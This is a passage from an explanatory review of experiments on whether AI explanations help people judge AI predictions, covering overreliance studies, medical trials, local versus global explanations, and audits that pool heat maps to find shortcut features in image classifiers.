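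The users in this example may have acted reasonably. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging people's reliance on AI by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person is sensible to accept the AI's answer, even in the rare case where it is wrong. By that standard, accepting 85% of the answers was wiser than accepting 70%. But to find out whether explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, researchers have to look at the two groups separately.

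Many early successes look like the example. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight studies in which explanations raised people's accuracy, and concluded that in every case the AI would have been more accurate alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Such a result doesn't show whether the explanations helped people to think or just persuaded them to defer to the AI.

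### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by always accepting the AI's answer. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 85–87% on the reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

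All participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, which LIME selected in some groups and a researcher selected in others. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher wrote or condensed from a textbook.

People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people without help and 84% for the AI. People who also saw LIME's explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

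Explanations had two opposite effects that don't show in the averages. When the AI was right, people who saw its answer explained tended to do better than those who saw only its confidence. When it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and logic questions. Bergomi and colleagues mention the term "white box paradox" for the danger that persuasive explanations of wrong advice will create unwarranted trust.

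Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less. If so, whether an explanation misleads people depends partly on how well they could have done without it.

### A model with nothing hidden

LIME only approximates a model, so a more accurate explanation might have done better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that was a weighted sum, adding, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All participants saw the same predicted price for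 an apartment, but only some also saw the weights.

People who saw the weights of a version of the model with two features were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments that the model overpriced. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without accounting for the small number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not, even though seeing the weights should have made the mistake easier to find. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one, and among those with a model, the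 ones who saw the weights did worse.

A second experiment, with prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave much the same results. In the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they learned there was a model, seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the figures on the screen had distracted people from the apartment's strange layout.

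The fourth experiment tested this idea with a message in red above the odd apartments, pointing out their unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the model's price more. Among them, being able to see the weights no longer made a significant difference.

The experiments tested one model on only a few unusual apartments, and the participants were not property experts. But the weights described the model exactly, so people did not miss its errors because of an unfaithful explanation. A plain remark about the apartment helped them more than seeing the full calculation.

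### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether medical professionals do better, especially when an explanation shows that a model relied on an obviously irrelevant part of an image. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

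Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The predictions for three of the six came from a standard model, and those for the other three came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

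Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). This difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the heat maps could have slightly worsened performance or recovered more than half of the loss.

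Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. The heat maps gave clinicians little or no protection against the biased predictions, but did not clearly make those predictions more persuasive, whereas explanations of wrong answers had done so in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks.

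The trial was an online survey with younger participants than average, so clinicians may behave differently on a ward. The researchers also note that other clinicians might understand such explanations better than those who make treatment decisions. The trial separated results by model, not by whether each prediction was right, and even a biased model is right about some patients.

### More recent medical trials

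A trial from April 2026 is more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

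Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures support only part of this. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of the time) and with the plain diagnosis (30.6%). When the diagnosis was right, they followed it more often with the reasoning (91–94% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also right) than with the plain diagnosis (81–90%). That is still better than in the opening example, where people also accepted more wrong answers.

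However, the groups did not receive equally good advice. The model got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. That difference of one case in 20 could by itself have raised the radiologists' score by up to about 4.5 points, if 90% of them followed the extra correct diagnosis. A regression that controlled for the accuracy of the advice still favoured the step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was equally good or bad for every group, they found no significant benefit, which may be partly because they had dropped the cases where the support made the most difference. The trial had only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of these two groups, too few to settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

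The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63–80% of the time. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. The language model by itself outperformed every group of radiologists, as the AI had in the older studies that Bansal and colleagues listed.

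Reviews of medical research also report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. A narrower review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, about 16% of its total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

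Counting the studies that report a benefit can mislead, because whether a study finds one depends on what it tested. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes people more willing to accept advice improves their accuracy. Similarly, the explanations in the opening example seem only to help if we look at just the 80 right answers.

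The largest reported gain comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which domain experts did real tasks with an AI, with or without heat maps explaining its predictions. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower for those who saw the heat maps. This ratio doesn't show how many errors the heat maps prevented, since a fall from 5% to 1% and one from 50% to 10% are both five-fold. But both groups worked with an AI, so having an AI can't by itself explain the difference.

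### What the meta-analyses compare

The main meta-analyses of people working with AI address a broader question than whether explanations improve decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed more than 100 experimental studies in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

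*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a much larger meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update with little human involvement. Its latest run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The two findings are compatible. If the users in the opening example would have scored 60% without the model, their 71% with explanations would be better than working alone but still worse than the model's 80%.

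Both averages measure the effect of AI assistance, not the added effect of explanations. An experiment can contribute to the benefit that *AutoAnalysis* found even if its explanations had no effect. To isolate the effect of explanations, an experiment needs a group that sees the predictions without them. The best experiments also report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

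Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, which is different from judging the model's reasoning.

An AI might say there is a way through a large maze and highlight a route. The user can follow that route much faster than they could find one. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's answer is right. The user does not need to know how the AI found the route, or even whether the explanation is faithful, because they can check the route against the maze.

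The risk score from the first section is a weighted sum of glucose and BMI. Patient A scored +1.2, with 1.0 from glucose and 0.2 from BMI. This explanation is perfectly faithful. The doctor can confirm that the patient's glucose is high and that the sum is correct, but neither check shows whether the patient will become ill. The accuracy of that prediction depends on whether the weights are right, on everything the model leaves out, and to some extent on chance.

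The doctor can still ask whether glucose is a sensible reason for concern. Fok and Weld argue that this check often fails because the doctor may accept a wrong prediction that comes with a believable reason, or reject a right one that comes with a bad reason. A doctor who correctly dismisses the reason without dismissing the prediction still has to work out the answer from scratch.

Two explanations can have the same format and still differ in whether people can use them to verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare two AI systems that both highlight text. One gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that states this, which is enough to verify the answer. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise near the beginning. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, but users have to read the rest of the review to find that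 out.

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. In another of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time, on a task with 1,000 possible answers. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and solve the rest alone. Their expected accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, which is 2 percentage points higher than without the AI.

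To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In only five did the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such advantage. The remaining three did, but either people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence, or the benefit of the explanations was unclear for another reason. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, so the list is not a strong test.

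### Making errors cheap to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They expected people to check an AI when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. In five studies, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

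Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighting made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes either. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

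The same information did not help when it was hard to use. Participants who received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze, accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. For another group, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer, but the group was very small.

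People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer than when they earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort, rather than an inevitable human bias. This conclusion seriously challenges the more pessimistic critics, who treat users' biases as the main obstacle.

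The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. Common methods such as SHAP and saliency maps don't guarantee that a wrong answer will have a visibly wrong explanation. For example, the heat map for a wrong diagnosis may highlight exactly the place where a doctor would look.

A visible fault in an explanation is not always enough to correct users' decisions. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the heat maps for the biased model highlighted areas outside the lungs, but seeing them did not restore clinicians' accuracy. A path through a wall proves that the suggested route is impossible, whereas a heat map over the bones shows at most that the model had a bad reason for its diagnosis, and the patient might still have pneumonia. Anyone can also see that a path crosses a wall, but a clinician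 has to know that the colours mark what the model used.

Some medical images are closer to the maze, because once a heat map points to a fracture, a radiologist can see it directly, however the model found it. But if the highlighted bone looks healthy, there may still be a fracture elsewhere, just as one impossible path does not prove that a maze has no exit. The heat maps in the manufacturing task may have helped in a similar way, by pointing workers to faults they could then inspect.

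### Showing explanations selectively

If explanations help with some predictions and mislead people about others, software could adapt what it shows to each case. Bansal and colleagues tested this idea. In their pilot study, highlighting evidence for both possible answers made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. The main study used "adaptive" explanations, which highlighted evidence for only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and also for the alternative when it was less confident.

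The AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors. For each kind of review, the researchers split the 50 examples at the median confidence, about 89%. The AI made one error in the more confident half (96% accuracy) and seven in the less confident half (72% accuracy).

As the researchers had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only its answer and confidence. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by a researcher did not significantly improve accuracy either, although people liked the researcher's highlights. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

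A rough calculation suggests why there was so little to gain. Suppose people followed the AI on the 25 beer reviews where it was more confident, and judged the other 25 themselves with their usual accuracy of 82%. They would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50 right, or 89%, which is what people actually scored when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This assumes that the reviews that were hard for the AI were no harder than usual for people, which may be false. Even so, to help, an explanation that depends on confidence has to add something that people can't already get from the confidence score.

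Bansal and colleagues point to two further obstacles. People had to notice the rare mistakes that the AI made with high confidence, and nothing on the screen warned them. When the AI was unsure, people had to both doubt its answer and find the right one.

The red message in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment was also selective, and it helped people correct the model. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. In practice, a second model would have to detect unusual cases, as they propose, and its errors would matter too. Ghassemi similarly suggests warning doctors when a model is likely to be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, and having people make their own prediction first.

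Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that made people think before they saw the AI's advice, including a wait before the explanation appeared. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Spitzer and colleagues cite medical research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who received them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A hospital that asks doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect them from some wrong advice but lose much of the benefit of good advice.

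## Experiments comparing local and global explanations

A loan officer who uses the same software every day sees explanations of hundreds of single predictions, and might learn from them how the model works. A developer could instead describe the whole model at the start and let the officer apply that description to each case. Researchers have tested both approaches, but seldom in the same experiment.

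### Learning a model one loan at a time

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested the first route with SHAP in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with each entry shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load another 16 requests as often as they liked, and could invent borrowers to see what the model predicted.

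These conditions were generous because the model used only seven features, each with two to four possible values, and so could distinguish just 384 kinds of borrower.

Forty people recruited through a university worked with a moderator, and 107 online workers did the task alone. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also knew the effect of each value and how the features interacted. After exploring the table, they described the model in writing, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw how many they had got right.

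| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding of the model lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group ended up less sure that they understood the model than before they saw any explanation. Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth. Psychologists use the term for the belief that we understand how something works, which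 fades when we have to explain it.

The test was demanding, since six of the questions asked which 20-percentage-point range the predicted risk fell in. The average answer was only about one range away from the right one, so people had learned something. Also, someone who rated their understanding as 4 was claiming only to know which features mattered more, which is easier than predicting the output. Nobody took the test after seeing the predictions without SHAP explanations, so we can't tell how much of what people learned came from SHAP.

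Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why seeing single cases did not lead to an understanding of the whole model. They understood each explanation but found it hard to know whether the case was typical. One thought that credit history determined the prediction, then looked at more requests and found an exception. Others remembered striking combinations, such as high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, but missed that another feature also contributed. SHAP gives each feature one score per borrower, which does not show whether the feature's effect depends on the borrower's other features. Some participants asked for groups of similar borrowers, an approach similar to the gradual move from single cases to the whole model that Carrillo and colleagues describe.

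### Learning a model from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test with heat maps and 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answer to each, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The maps appeared only while people were studying, so people had to work out a rule from them and apply it to images without a map to benefit.

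The researchers used three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- A model told huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with snow.
- A model sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- A model distinguished two species of fox, the kit fox and the red fox.

The model had got half of the dog examples and half of the fox examples wrong, so knowing the animals was little help in predicting its answers. In each task, one group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas without using the model. The table shows each group's average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the methods.

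| Maps shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Local explanations can teach people how a model behaves, at least when the rule is simple. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points for the dogs. The best methods added about 10 points for the leaves, and none of the six tested methods helped with the foxes.

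Colin and colleagues looked for the reason in what the maps highlighted. When the maps mark snow in one photograph and grass in another, a viewer can easily see the difference. But when they mark the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still has to guess whether the model responded to the ears' shape, their size or something else. The researchers used software to measure how alike the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when those areas were more alike. This supports Grote's complaint that heat maps show people where to look but not which feature to notice there.

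The evidence that this is the reason is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The fox model was a strong network, and half of the examples were its mistakes. Those mistakes may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 photographs, whatever the maps showed.

More surprisingly, methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful, and if anything slightly less. The scores came from removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and measuring how far the model's output fell. Baer and colleagues, by contrast, found that people predicted a system's answers much less well when its heat maps highlighted the wrong place. The two findings are compatible because Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight, whereas the methods here also produced maps that differed in detail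 and readability. Removing pixels is also an imperfect test of faithfulness.

Baer and colleagues' experiment left open whether a bad map is worse than none. Colin and colleagues suggest that it is, but their control group provides weak evidence. Accuracy with the control maps was three to four points lower than with no map for the dogs and foxes, but slightly higher for the leaves.

### A global explanation for one patient

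The second route starts from a description of the model. A doctor who consults that description to decide whether to believe one patient's result is using a global explanation at the individual level. It is difficult to work out what the description implies for that patient. For example, glucose came first in the ranking in the first section, but that was no guide to patient C's score.

In 2024, the Radiological Society of North America published a trial that directly compared local and global explanations. The participants were 220 doctors in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, first without help and then with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

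One group of doctors saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. The researchers treated this as a global explanation because it shows the standard the system applies to every patient.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray |
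|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Local explanations clearly did better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, global explanations did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The trial had only 429 readings with wrong advice, so it could have missed a real effect. Across all readings, doctors were right 75.7% of the time with boxes and 70.7% with typical X-rays.

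More than half of the gain when the advice was right came from two of the eight cases. With a box, accuracy rose from 46% to 64% for a broken rib and from 80% to 97% for a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The box seems to have helped with the broken rib because it let doctors check for the break directly, as Fok and Weld recommend, whereas an X-ray of someone else's broken rib does not.

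The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, which is how quickly doctors aligned their diagnosis with the advice. The boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. In RSNA's press release, Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned against relying too much on the computer, "because AI is not always right". The concern is reasonable, but speed is an ambiguous measure because a doctor who accepts a diagnosis quickly may have skipped checking it or may have used the box to check it faster.

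The benefit of boxes also depended on whether the doctor was a radiologist and on the confidence the system displayed. With correct advice, boxes clearly helped the non-radiologists only when the displayed confidence was high, and the radiologists only when it was low. However, the researchers drew tighter boxes and picked more typical X-rays for the high-confidence cases, so confidence and the quality of the explanation changed together.

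The trial has two larger limits as a comparison of local and global explanations. Radiologists made both kinds by hand to imitate a good system, so neither could be unfaithful in the way that real heat maps often are. A single typical X-ray also gives very little information about a model. A doctor can't learn from it which patients the model tends to misdiagnose or whether the model relies on a hospital's mark. The trial is good evidence that pointing at the finding works better than showing an example, but weaker evidence about global explanations in general.

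### Judging whether a decision is fair

Fairness is a harder test for local explanations because a model can treat a whole group badly without any one case looking wrong. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Explaining Models* with 160 online workers and a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They compared two styles of local explanation with two global ones.

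The local styles were better at exposing unfairness that affected particular defendants, although some of the differences were only marginally significant. If a defendant's race tips a borderline prediction from low risk to high, an explanation of that case can reveal it, while a general statement that race has a small influence on the model would make it easy to miss.

Dodge and colleagues suggest that local explanations may expose unfair treatment of an individual, while global explanations may expose bias in the whole model. Their results support the claim about local explanations better than the one about global explanations. When they retrained the model on data processed to reduce bias, people rated its decisions as fairer overall, but the study did not show that global explanations made the original bias easier to spot. Global explanations did make the model seem fairer to people who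 already trusted machine learning, whereas an auditor would want an explanation to make such people examine the model more closely.

### Tables, text and images

Whether local or global explanations work better may depend on the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) try to explain why global explanations improved people's understanding or trust in some studies but only added to their workload in others. They propose that global explanations help when a prediction comes from a table of data, because users want to know what each variable does. They suggest that users need global explanations less with text or images, because they can look at the evidence themselves.

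The idea is plausible and fits the X-ray trial, but it rests on only four studies, two that found a benefit from global explanations and two that found none. One of the favourable studies, by Dodge and colleagues, measured judgements of fairness rather than the quality of decisions. The survey classifies one of the two that found no benefit as using a table of data, where global explanations should have helped. Only one study, which used text, therefore supports the other half of the pattern.

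Ziadeh and Knoche also conclude that experts in a field rely more on global explanations than on local ones, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. But the study they cite for this recruited online workers, whom they describe as having no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed tested the experts the system was meant for.

Their more practical suggestion for images is to tell users what the AI can find and what it is likely to miss. A radiologist who knows that a system often overlooks small fractures can search for them whenever it reports that an X-ray is normal. The radiologist can apply this global information directly to a single case without having to guess how the model reached its answer.

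### Feeling that one understands

Other researchers have asked people how well they think they understand each kind of explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether charts of explanations seem clearer when accompanied by text from a language model. Their 128 online participants rated four local charts and three global ones, each with and without the text. The study found no difference between local and global charts in how much the text helped.

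On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.36 points for local charts and 0.32 for global ones. Trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points for both kinds of chart. These similar gains don't show that the charts themselves were equally clear. Truss and colleagues add that failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

Averaging their figures for ratings with and without text gives a perceived understanding of about 3.9 for the local charts and 3.7 for the global ones. But each chart came from a different scenario, and the global charts alone ranged from 3.3 to 3.9, so the gap may have nothing to do with whether a chart was local or global.

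More importantly, these ratings measure perception, not accuracy. Nobody had to predict what a model would do or find an error in it, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Some of the texts also gave people a separate reason to trust the system. The text for a heat map of a circuit board said that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That may well be true, but it does not help anyone read the map.

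The chart rated highest for understanding, at 4.26, was a local one that highlighted words in one person's biography to explain a prediction of that person's job. People agreed that they understood how the model worked, although they had seen it work only once. The lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study had given similarly confident ratings until they saw their test results. In the X-ray trial, doctors did not rate the two kinds of explanation as significantly different in usefulness, even though one made them more accurate.

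## Audits that pool explanations to find faults in a model

Ghassemi doubts that explanations help doctors with single patients. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of the 2020 talk, Ghassemi recommends using them to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. The best support for this advice comes from audits that found faults nobody had deliberately introduced.

### The tag on the horse pictures

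*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector model. Both recognised horses, trains and cars very accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels by passing it back through the model's layers.

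For certain horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the picture's source. The researchers found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's confidence that the picture showed a horse dropped sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

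The first clue therefore came from reading single maps, but nobody can read thousands of them carefully. The researchers developed a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis to do part of the work:

1. Software makes a heat map for every picture of a class, such as horses.
2. A clustering algorithm puts maps with similar patterns into groups.
3. A person looks at typical maps from each group and works out what they have in common.
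4. If a group looks suspicious, the person alters the feature in question and checks whether the prediction changes.

The Fisher vector model's horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

This only confirmed a fault that the researchers already knew about. The neural network was a better test, because they had inspected its maps for all 20 object classes and missed a fault. Clustering showed that its aeroplane maps fell into very distinct groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the borders, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that pooling explanations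 can reveal a fault that experts miss when they read them one at a time.

Ordinary testing on PASCAL VOC did not reveal either fault, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same peculiarities. Testing the Fisher vector model on horse pictures from another collection would probably have shown that it was unreliable, but not that the tag was the reason.

### Letters and shoulders on COVID-19 X-rays

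DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks in much the same way as the developers of several published systems. X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images compiled from scientific papers and websites, while X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the disease. In ordinary testing, the networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

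That drop showed a fault but not its cause. Simpler models transferred no better, so the networks' complexity did not explain the drop. Saliency maps suggested some likely causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These letters looked different in the two sources. Other maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the image or the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained image generators to make X-rays from one group look like X-rays from the other, and the generators often added or removed the letters.

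DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. They swapped the letters between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the second patient by about a million, a bigger increase than almost any of 1,000 random patch swaps produced. In another patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These single examples show that the network could depend heavily on such features, but not how often it did.

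The outside test alone would have been enough reason for a hospital not to buy this system. The explanations helped to identify the cause, which a developer needs to know to fix the training data. They also revealed a problem that outside tests can miss, because patients' positions differed between the two groups in the Spanish data too, and a network could get some of those X-rays right by relying on position. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics.

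This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because explanations were not the only way to find these faults. Averaging all the images from each source also showed the differences in letters and borders, without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks datasets using models, called detectives, that can each detect only one kind of shortcut. If a detective that detects only sharpness can tell COVID-19 X-rays from others, the dataset contains a sharpness shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one open-access collection but not in three that medical professionals had curated. A heat map is poorly suited to showing such a fault, because sharpness has no particular location. But the detectives find only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for, and can't show whether a given model uses them.

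### Why repetition helps

An auditor with 100 maps can judge whether a pattern is due to chance more easily than a doctor with one. If random mistakes put the highlight in a particular corner 5% of the time, the auditor would expect about five such maps, and 20 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor can then cut out whatever is in the corner and rerun the model to test whether it relies on that part of the image. If it doesn't, the auditor has lost only some time.

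Pooling explanations protects only against random mistakes. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight outlines whatever the network has learned, so a thousand of its maps would repeat the same misleading pattern. Pooled explanations can suggest which faults to test for, but only the test can confirm them. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a review of AI in cancer imaging, similarly advises treating maps that repeatedly highlight image borders as a reason for concern, and a map that highlights a tumour as only a hypothesis to check.

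### Audits from 2024 to 2026

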